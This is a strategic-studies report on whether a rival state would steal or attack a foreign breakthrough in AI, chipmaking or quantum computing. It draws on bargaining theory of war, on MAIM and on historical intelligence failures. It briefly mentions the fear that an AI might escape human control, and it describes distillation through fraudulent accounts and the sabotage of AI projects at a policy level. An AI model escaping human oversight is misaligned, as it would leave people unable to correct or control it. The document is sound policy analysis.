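# Attack or Theft: How a Rival State Would Respond to a Foreign Breakthrough in Advanced Computing

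## What is the question, and what could the rival do?

Advanced computing is a main field of rivalry between the United States and China. Chips and software used in business and science also help to design weapons, break codes and run armed forces. One state may gain a computing capability that the other cannot soon match, such as an AI model far better than any other, a way of making chips that nobody else has mastered, or a quantum computer that can decrypt other governments' secrets. Strategists disagree about how the other state would respond, and above all about whether it would attack the new capability or steal it.

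This report calls the state with the breakthrough the leader and the state that must respond the rival. Most of the literature treats the United States as the leader. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point to several American advantages in AI development and to the chance that a small lead would compound into a large one. But the roles could be reversed. In the exercise behind *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, participants debated what harm the United States might suffer if China made the breakthrough first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises American officials to prepare to steal the technology if that happens, and to rehearse decisions about when they might intervene before it does.

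### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI vary. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that AGI must be able to improve itself without human help. This matters to a state considering theft, because a self-improving system could soon surpass a stolen copy that lacked enough hardware to improve as well.

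Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough chips. Compute is processing power, meaning both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific review.

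The rival's worst fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states. Under Patell and Guest's demanding definition, the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Against a nuclear power, the leader would have to limit the expected harm from retaliation to something short of disaster. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would make this possible, but they think a rival's fear of it could be dangerous even if mistaken. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further, arguing that the usual reason for racing towards superintelligence, the assumption that it would give a decisive military advantage, also implies that the race would raise the risk of war between great powers.

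A preventive attack uses force to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that opponent is imminent. A preemptive attack is a first strike against an opponent that the attacker believes is about to attack. Bombing a data centre because of what its AI might be able to do in two years would be preventive. If the leading state were already preparing to use that AI against the rival's nuclear forces, the same bombing would be preemptive. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not. He also points out that the state with AGI might itself attack to keep others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

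Espionage is the secret gathering of information, and theft of technology is espionage aimed at copying a capability. Sabotage is covert damage to a programme, by cyber or physical means, short of an open military strike. The word attack covers both sabotage and open strikes, and the boundary between them is blurred. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes sabotage as starting with cyberattacks and the corruption of models and possibly escalating to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Such destruction seems hard to keep covert.

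Deterrence means preventing an act, either by threatening punishment or by making the act unlikely to succeed, which strategists call denial. A state can practise denial by hardening a data centre or keeping spare capacity elsewhere, but it has to pay for these measures in advance. Threatening retaliation may cost less, but it works poorly against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. States can try to deter thieves as well as saboteurs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting American AI, recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, to the theft of model weights and to attacks on AI infrastructure.

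### The rival AI deployment problem

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, put the dilemma in a general form in 2022. An actor has highly convincing evidence that a competitor will, with a probability above 75 per cent, be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It worries that this would threaten its values or interests. Belfield called its predicament the rival AI deployment problem. (By "rival" he meant the state about to deploy, that is, the leader.)

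He made four assumptions:

- Advanced AI arrives abruptly, as a single system.
- States, and not companies or universities, are the key players.
- Some states regard deployment by a competitor as a threat.
- They know with high confidence how far the competitor's programme has come.

Belfield assumed an abrupt arrival because it makes the tensions sharper, but he found gradual progress more plausible. He also listed intelligence failures that cast doubt on the last of his assumptions, such as American surprise at how quickly the Soviet Union acquired an atomic bomb. The assumption about states may still fit the United States, where companies build the leading models, because the rival's decision depends on how it sees those companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm's laboratory, as an extension of American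 state power.

Belfield saw three responses: acquiescence, an agreement before deployment, and the threat of coercive action. He thought that great powers would rarely acquiesce, though he conceded that the United States did not strike the Soviet Union while it was acquiring the atomic and then the hydrogen bomb. An agreement would settle when the leader could deploy its system and for what purposes. It would face a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Belfield suggested partial remedies, including advance warning of large training runs and inspection of data centres, but was unsure they would be enough. He divided coercive action into sanctions, clandestine operations and further escalation, up to military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme, his running example, had faced the use or threat of all three. He concluded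 that an agreement might be the least bad option.

Theft has a minor place in this scheme. Belfield adapted the scholar Ben Buchanan's division of cyberattacks to split clandestine operations into espionage, sabotage and destabilisation (using leaks or disinformation to undermine support for a project). He included under espionage copying the model or its code to deploy it oneself, ideally before the competitor does. It seems odd to classify this as coercion, since a stolen copy puts no pressure on the leader, who may never learn of it. Belfield judged that sabotage and destabilisation would arguably only delay a determined adversary, but he did not compare theft with them. He also did not list building a capability of one's own, perhaps because two years would be too short.

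### Six responses

With theft set apart from coercion, and building added, the rival has six options.

| Response | Effect on the leader's capability | Effect on the rival's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the lead | None | None |
| Build one's own | None | Rises, probably slowly |
| Bargain | Limited, if the leader keeps its word | May rise, if the leader agrees to share |
| Steal | None | Rises, if the rival can use what it takes |
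| Sabotage | Delayed or degraded | None |
| Strike | Damaged or destroyed | None, or falls if the leader retaliates |

A rival that accepts the breakthrough is not necessarily surrendering. Patell and Guest suggest that it might expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, either because it would catch up in AI or because it would find strength elsewhere. A rival that builds its own AI may also have a goal other than matching the breakthrough. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described a Chinese effort that spans chips, computing infrastructure, models and applications, and said that the policymakers behind it are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, an American breakthrough in AGI might alarm Beijing less than Americans expect.

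Sanctions fit best under bargaining, since they are a way to apply pressure. The Obama administration and its allies used them to bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Belfield noted that mainly the United States and its allies can use sanctions, because they control the reserve currency and much of the world's cloud computing, although China could restrict some trade. So an American government facing a Chinese breakthrough would have more options short of force than a Chinese government facing an American one.

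### How theft and attack differ

Suppose the leader stands at 10 on some common scale and the rival at 4. A theft that raises the rival to 9 and an attack that lowers the leader to 5 both shrink the gap from six points to one. A government that cared only about the gap would choose whichever was easier and more likely to work. But theft leaves both states with a powerful technology and an attack leaves neither with it, which matters a great deal if the rival wants the technology for its own sake. This is one reason China might not attack at all. On Mueller's account, its leaders might be content to follow fast behind American pioneers, believing that China would put AGI to better use. Preventive action might then look counterproductive, and espionage would be a priority.

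A rival that mainly fears what the technology could do to it may reach the opposite conclusion. If AGI let a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike, having its own copy would make the rival safer only if that copy helped it protect its forces or threaten the leader in return. Some governments may also fear the AI itself, and a government that thinks a system may escape human control has little reason to want a second copy of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the development of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) among the possible motives for sabotage, alongside a competitor's strategic advantage.

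The effects of an attack or a theft may not last. The leader can rebuild what an attack destroyed, and it can keep improving its technology while the thief's copy stays the same. But a rival with lasting access to the leader's secrets could steal each new version. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage from AI short-lived. Repeated attacks seem harder than repeated thefts, since the leader would be on guard after the first attack and might retaliate. Theft is also easier to hide. Mueller presumes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. Smaller attacks might not be traced to the attacker, but he expects that they would also tend to achieve less.

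A rival can also do both. It might copy a model and then wreck the equipment that the leader needs to run it, which would raise the rival's 4 and lower the leader's 10 on the scale above. Spying normally comes before sabotage, because a saboteur has to know what to hit. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their list of tactics starts with espionage. An intruder in the leader's network may be able to use the same access for copying or for damage. Once the leader notices damage, the intruder will probably lose that access and may lose the chance to steal, so a rival that wants to keep both options open has reason to steal first.

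### What a thief could copy and an attacker could destroy

A rival would want to copy the weights, code and training methods of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time. Weights are digital files, and a perfect copy can leave the original untouched. A rival without access to the files can try distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. When the leader forbids this, developers open fraudulent accounts, ask the model huge numbers of questions and train on the answers, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026. They acquire some of the model's abilities but not the model itself.

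Destroying the weights would be much harder than copying them, because the leader can keep backups in many places. An attacker would do better to target the people and infrastructure behind the model. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies and the researchers themselves. Theft and attack would therefore mostly have different targets, since a spy can copy files but cannot carry off the buildings and machines that a missile can destroy. Even a successful strike might leave the leader with its model intact but too few chips to make full use of it.

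Theft is less promising when the breakthrough is a chipmaking process. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and a spy could copy the designs, recipes and machine settings. But much of the other knowledge required is tacit, held by people and not recorded in documents, so recruiting engineers may be more useful to the rival than stealing files. The process also needs equipment that few firms can supply. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, has long been the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Destroying leading-edge factories is simpler, at least physically, because they are few, immobile and slow to replace, but it may be harder politically. Rendall and colleagues observe that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States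 and China. A strike on factories there would hit a third party and harm many other countries that depend on its chips, perhaps including the attacker.

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, and a large enough one could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's communications. The algorithm for doing this has been public since 1994, so a thief would want hardware designs, control software and error-correction techniques, and would still have to build the machine, much as with chips. A quantum computer might be the most inviting of the three targets for an attacker, because the leader might have only one or two and they are delicate. Many designs work only at temperatures close to absolute zero.

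Theft would also help the rival less here than in the other two cases, because owning a code-breaking machine does not stop the leader from reading the rival's messages. New encryption would, and the rival can adopt it without stealing or destroying anything. The American standards agency NIST published its first standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers in 2024. But new encryption does not protect old messages that the leader has already intercepted and stored. Those would stay unreadable only if the leader lost its machine, and only until it built another.

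## Would the rival discover the breakthrough, and believe it?

Before a government can respond to a foreign breakthrough by attack or theft, it must detect some sign of the breakthrough, believe that sign, and believe that the new capability matters. Governments have failed at each of these steps, and they have also responded to leads that did not exist. Some rivals that appear to accept another state's lead may not have noticed it.

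### Codebreaking and secrecy

During the Second World War, British engineers built Colossus, an electronic computer that helped break the cipher on the German high command's teleprinter messages. It used around 2,500 valves, according to Forces News, and helped the Allies learn that Hitler expected the 1944 invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, not in Normandy. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, but only a handful were involved with Colossus (Ward, 2013, *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*). After the war, officials had eight of the ten machines destroyed. *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer*, in Silicon UK, quotes a statement from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that this was partly because the technology was so effective that the agency kept using it until the early 1960s. The government released photographs of Colossus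 only in 1975.

Germany received no clear signal, so it made no response. If it had learned of Colossus, it could have changed its cipher, which would have removed most of the machine's value, and it would hardly have needed to bomb or copy it. A codebreaking advance is therefore worth most while it stays hidden. Its owner even has to be careful about acting on what it reads, because too many well-informed moves would warn the enemy. A weapon meant to deter, by contrast, works only if the other side knows about it, so its owner has reason to show it off or exaggerate it.

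A state that built a codebreaking quantum computer would have the same reason to hide it as Britain had to hide Colossus, and other governments might see no sign of it for years. A government that expects somebody to build such a computer can still respond without attack or theft by changing its encryption in advance, and it does not need good spies to do so.

The change is under way but far from complete. NIST's 2024 standards include one for agreeing on secret keys and two for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In March 2025 the agency chose another key-agreement method, based on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the first. Under its draft timetable, American federal agencies would start to drop the older methods after 2030 and stop using them after 2035. Britain is also aiming for 2035, and China began collecting proposals for its own standards in February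 2025.

Web browsing has moved fastest. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it carried already used quantum-resistant key agreement. Signatures and hard-to-update equipment are changing more slowly. Key agreement is a sensible place to start because a rival can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, whereas it can't forge a signature until it has a working quantum computer. A secret quantum breakthrough today would still expose a great deal, but it should expose less as more systems switch.

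### What Stalin knew at Potsdam

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, President Truman walked over to Stalin at the Potsdam conference and told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to the State Department's *Editor's Note*, no official record of the conversation has been found, so historians rely on memoirs. Stalin seemed barely interested, and James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, concluded that Stalin had not grasped the importance of the news. Truman still insisted in 1959 that Stalin had known no more about the bomb than "the man in the moon".

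The Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* says Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the project since the autumn of 1941. In *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, the historian Michael Gordin cites Marshal Zhukov's recollection that Stalin told his foreign minister the same evening that they must talk to the head of the Soviet bomb project about speeding up the work. The Americans had failed to keep their secret and had also misjudged how much the Soviets knew, a mistake a leader today could repeat.

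Yet Stalin had done little with his early warning. He reluctantly approved a small project during the war and ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima alerted him to the bomb's strategic importance, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of the same research, asks what would have happened if Stalin and his secret police chief, Beria, had listened to their own spies. Stalin may have held back partly because the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare for a weapon that might not work. Good espionage had not persuaded him of the bomb's importance, but a public demonstration did so within days.

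### The first Soviet test

Four years later the Americans also misjudged a rival's progress. On 24 August 1949 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error largely to a mistaken view of the Soviet uranium supply. Relying on pre-war geological surveys, the analysts believed the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and they thought Western export controls were depriving its programme of equipment. They also used the American project as a timetable, which made too little allowance for Soviet espionage, captured German scientists, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

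The analysts had better evidence. In January 1947, a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed this but discounted it because they decided that the known ore reserves could not support a programme of that size. Steury reports hubris as one explanation and suggests another, that analysts trained as scientists were not used to relying on covert sources.

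The United States learned of the test from radioactive debris that one of its weather planes collected on special filters while flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Burr (2009), who compiled the declassified documents, reports that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September, three days before Truman publicly announced the test. Moscow did not know that the detection system existed, and had wanted secrecy so as not to spur the Americans on. The announcement did spur them on, helping to prompt NSC 68, a government report that called for a huge increase in military spending.

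Here the rival in effect discovered the breakthrough by luck and good engineering, after its analysts had ruled it out. Training a powerful AI model leaves nothing as distinctive as the debris from a nuclear test, which a plane can collect thousands of kilometres away.

### The missile gap

American intelligence went on to miss practically every important Soviet advance in missiles, including the first tests of an intercontinental missile and the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2020). It then overestimated Soviet progress, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely announced that his country had organised mass production of these missiles.

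In a 1960 estimate, the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The Army and Navy predicted about 50, and the CIA's figure fell between the two. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that all of these were too high, and that the highest came from the Air Force, the service likely to gain most from a large threat. The first Soviet missile was so unwieldy that the military deployed it at only one site. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

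It took the Americans years to establish that the Soviet Union had few missiles, because they had to check every place where missiles might stand. U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the other possible sites. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. American estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell sharply that September.

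By then the United States had already responded to the supposed lead. It had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and put new money into scientific education. Khrushchev's boasts had helped cause the American build-up he presumably hoped to discourage. A state that exaggerates its progress in AI to attract investors or impress other governments could run the same risk.

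### What a rival can see of an AI lead

Some signs of an AI lead are hard to hide. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Buildings of that size show up on satellite images, and they need power lines, cooling and usually planning permission. Spending is visible too. Chan said Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. And when a company releases a product, a foreign government can test it.

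Chinese developers often publish their models' weights along with detailed technical reports, while most leading American models are closed and available only through paid services. This should make Chinese models easier for Americans to study than American models are for the Chinese. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. But a rival can test only what the leader has released, so any such comparison could be badly wrong if either side kept its best model for internal use.

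New algorithms may leave no outward trace. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. American analysts might count chips instead, but this could mislead them much as counting uranium did. Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones despite export controls. Chan attributes this partly to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. An American estimate that started from China's known chips and assumed American efficiency would resemble the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb. It might still be right, since Chan also thinks a shortage of computing power holds Chinese firms back.

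Large projects may also become easier to conceal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney point to underground data centres and to training spread over many sites. Even a project in plain view may be hard to judge, they argue, because the rival must work out what the AI could do as a weapon. Oscar Delaney, writing alone, is more optimistic about detection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments for and against MAIM. He expects China to follow American AI closely, since its spies are capable and American laboratories probably cannot keep them out. He also expects progress to be gradual enough for China to notice, though a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise it. But he concedes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development. Stalin faced roughly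 this problem before Hiroshima, when his spies had told him about the American bomb project.

### Is there a line to watch for?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no unambiguous event like a missile launch or a nuclear test. If the leader adds chips and enlarges its training runs a little at a time, no single step clearly calls for a response, and the rival may let the decisive moment pass. Delaney adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, so American supremacy would depend on the size of the lead over China, and a one-week lead would not automatically secure it.

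A reader who appears to be one of MAIM's authors replied beneath the joint article, proposing to draw the line at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He wrote that this would probably take months, that other states could detect it, and that states could tell one another in advance which projects alarm them. Delaney grants that automated research is the most commonly suggested line but calls it fuzzy, since automation can increase by degrees. He also argues that a threat can deter without an exact line. Nobody knows precisely what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot anything down.

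The vague line seems a bigger problem for detection than for deterrence. Outsiders can photograph a data centre, but they would need spies or access to the laboratory's network to learn whether people or machines are directing the research inside. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might therefore prefer laboratories not to adopt the strongest security, so that rivals can monitor them. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States deliberately makes its progress hard to assess. That might frustrate an attacker, but it could also lead a frightened rival to assume the worst, as Americans did about Soviet missiles.

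### Do leaders believe in a decisive AI lead?

Chan's testimony is the clearest recent statement that Chinese policymakers are pursuing something other than AGI. He cites the government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, which aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Beijing also prioritizes robots and other physical uses, where China's factories give it an advantage. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear committed to racing to superintelligence.

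The evidence is mixed. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, a leading body of the Communist Party, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Public plans would also reveal little about a secret project. Delaney estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He is guessing what Chinese officials would fear later, whereas Chan describes what they want now, so the two views do not flatly contradict each other. Delaney's estimate is also one researcher's judgement, and he acknowledges that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's language models can lead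 to superintelligence.

American leaders talk more as if there were a race to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the commission's recommendation is not government policy, and Trump may want to win at AI without expecting it to disarm China. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it.

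The two governments may therefore err in different directions. Beijing might learn of an American breakthrough but underrate it until a demonstration changed its mind, as Stalin did with the atomic project. Washington has more people inclined to see a decisive lead, and might mistake an ordinary Chinese programme for one. It could also miss a real lead if it relied too heavily on its export controls. These beliefs affect how strong the incentive to attack would be, and they could change quickly. Stalin's priorities shifted within weeks of Hiroshima, and he still had time to build his own bomb.

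## When does an expected loss of power lead a state to attack?

A rival that learns of the breakthrough and takes it seriously will expect to be weaker, relative to the leader, in a few years than it is today. Some states have gone to war because they expected such a decline, but others have let a competitor overtake them, as Britain did with the United States around 1900. Political scientists explain the difference with the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

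### Why a deal usually exists

The standard statement of the theory is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon began by asking why governments ever fight, since war kills people and destroys wealth. Two governments that agreed on how a war would probably turn out could divide the prize accordingly and avoid those losses.

Suppose a state and its rival dispute a benefit, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 a year. Both value next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If each has an even chance of winning a war for the whole stream, and each would suffer losses worth 1 from the war, then each expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting. Their expected total from war is 8, while peace would leave them 10 to divide. Any division that gives the rival between 4 and 6 is better for both than war.

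Fearon considered several reasons why states fight anyway, and two matter here. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it, so they may disagree about who would win. The second is the commitment problem, which Belfield saw as an obstacle to an agreement on AI. It can cause a war even between governments that agree on all the facts.

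### How a shift of power defeats the deal

The leader might offer the rival a generous share forever, but next year the leader will be strong enough to demand more for itself, and no court can enforce the promise. So the rival ignores the promise and considers what the leader will have reason to give it later. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adopts the usual assumption, taken from work by Robert Powell, that the rising state makes the offers and concedes just enough to leave the declining state indifferent between peace and war. The weaker the rival becomes, the smaller that concession is.

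In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that a shift of power causes war when it is large and fast compared with what the rising state can hand over in the meantime. The example can show this. Let q1 be the rival's chance of winning a war now, q2 its chance after the shift, and c the cost of war to the rival. Fighting now is worth q1V − c. If the rival waits, the most it can get this year is the whole benefit, 1. From next year it gets what it could then expect from fighting, q2V − c, or nothing if that figure is negative, because then nobody would believe its threat to fight. So it attacks if

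q1V − c > 1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 0 and q2V − c)

| Case | q1 | q2 | c | Attack now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attack |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| Large shift, nuclear war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | −25 | 1 | Wait |

In the first case, the leader would have to give the rival 4 this year to keep the peace, but only 1 is available. In the second, the leader can keep the peace by giving the rival 0.85 this year and 0.35 each year after that. In the third, the rival expects to lose the whole benefit, but it would lose three times as much by fighting.

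The speed of the loss matters as much as its size. Suppose the rival's chance of victory falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight years, by five percentage points a year, instead of all at once. The total loss of power is the same as in the first case, but with a war cost of 1, the leader can now compensate the rival every year, so the rival never attacks.

These results depend on some strong assumptions: power shifts only once, both governments know the numbers, and a war settles the dispute for good. In practice, a raid on data centres might only postpone the shift. The model also has the leader make all the offers, which makes waiting worse for the rival. If the rival made the offers after the shift, and war would still cost the leader 1, the rival could keep 2. Waiting would then be worth 2.8 to the rival in the first case, still less than the 4 from attacking.

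Governments also have options between peace and war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* adds trade barriers to the standard model and contrasts them with "hassling", limited force that affects the shift of power. In that model, the barriers don't affect the shift but shrink the benefit the two states are dividing, so they may weaken the declining state's motive for war. Sabotaging an AI project would be hassling. American export controls on chips don't fit neatly into either category, because they restrict trade and are also meant to slow China down.

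### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped the assumption that a state knows for certain it will lose power. They argued that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which an opponent may not be able to see. If the opponent can see them, it can deter them by threatening war. If it can't, the other state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the opponent may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

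In the same example, suppose the rival thinks there is a probability p that the leader's project will cut its chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.1, and that otherwise nothing will change. If war costs 1, the rival attacks once p exceeds about 0.17. If war costs 3, p has to exceed 0.44. If war costs 30, the rival doesn't attack even when it is certain its chance of victory will fall. Debs and Monteiro reached a similar conclusion, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against an opponent that is not arming.

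*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, makes a common argument for optimism when it doubts that either country's intelligence on the other's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The argument is persuasive if the war would be ruinous, but less so if the rival thinks it can act without much harm to itself, for instance by covert sabotage, because then it may not need much evidence.

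AI also differs from the weapons programmes that Debs and Monteiro had in mind. An American company may build a huge data centre to serve its customers even if Washington has not decided to arm. A Chinese threat would then have to stop a commercial industry, not just a government project. MAIM relies on the first half of Debs and Monteiro's argument, in which the rival can see the project and its threat prevents the shift in power. But if the rival cannot see the decisive progress, the second half may apply better.

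### Burdette and Demelash on the race to AGI

Burdette and Demelash apply this reasoning to AI most fully in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the final version of a working paper they published in May 2025. They asked how continued rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability. They did not try to settle whether AGI is technically close.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, sets out the four variables in their framework:

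- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the other state is inevitable.

In the example, the first three correspond roughly to the drop from q1 to q2, the chance of success in q1, and c. The fourth covers both armed conflict and the fear that the other state will make excessive demands once it is stronger. Without such a fear, a government has little reason to attack however far it falls behind, so an American breakthrough would alarm China more than it would alarm Canada.

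Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may believe it has time to catch up, because it would lose, say, forty points of power over eight years rather than in one.

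They then worked through three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that war is improbable in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The working paper made this comparison about "preventive war", while the final version used "preventive attacks", which could also include strikes short of war.

The paper's variables suggest some reasons why preserving a monopoly would be the stronger motive. A state that lacks AGI has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has used and attack an opponent at least as strong as itself. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do, and may have better means of attacking and of defending itself against retaliation.

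The example gives another reason, which is that a state has more to gain by fighting while it is ahead. The rival in the table, whose chance of victory is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, attacks only if war costs less than 4. A state with a monopoly on AGI, whose chance of victory is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 because the other state is catching up, attacks if war costs less than 8. The drop is the same size in both cases, and in both the state that is gaining strength makes the offers. Neither state would attack if war cost 30.

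If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leading state is more likely than its rival to start a war over AGI, to stop the rival from catching up through research or theft. A rival that foresees such an attack has a further reason to act before the leading state's monopoly begins, but it would have to act on weaker evidence and from a weaker position.

### When a nuclear-armed rival might still attack

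The third row of the table seems to rule out an attack by one nuclear power on another. This result depends on the assumptions that the rival can lose no more than the disputed benefit by waiting and that any attack would cause a nuclear war, but a government might believe neither.

The rival may fear something worse than losing the benefit. If it thinks AGI will let the leader disarm it next year and then dominate it, the zero in the formula becomes a loss. The rival would then prefer even a nuclear war if it expected that loss to exceed about 29, which is close to the loss from the war itself. It would therefore have to think that domination by the leader was roughly as bad as nuclear war.

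Delaney thinks Chinese leaders would probably foresee disempowerment, meaning either the removal of the Communist Party from power or the end of China's status as a great power. These are very different outcomes. Other countries have survived losing great-power status, and few people in them would have preferred a nuclear war. But leaders who expected to lose office, and perhaps their lives, might weigh that choice differently from the country as a whole.

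The other possibility is that the rival expects to keep the fighting limited. Suppose a strike brings the rival 1 unit of harm if the fighting stays limited and 30 if it leads to nuclear war. With q1 at 0.5 and q2 at 0.1, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of escalation below about 10 per cent. So even a government that wants to avoid nuclear war may attack if it is confident that the fighting will stay limited. The 10 per cent threshold depends on invented numbers, and a government that valued its cities more highly would attack only if it thought escalation much less likely.

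In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected an irrevocable shift that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. But those leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. A government could hold any one of these beliefs, but it would need to hold all of them at once to attack, which helps explain why the two researchers call war improbable.

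### How far would AGI shift power?

All this depends on how much power AGI would bring, which is disputed. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage if a decisive "wonder weapon" suddenly emerged from it (The Washington Times, 2025). Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate.

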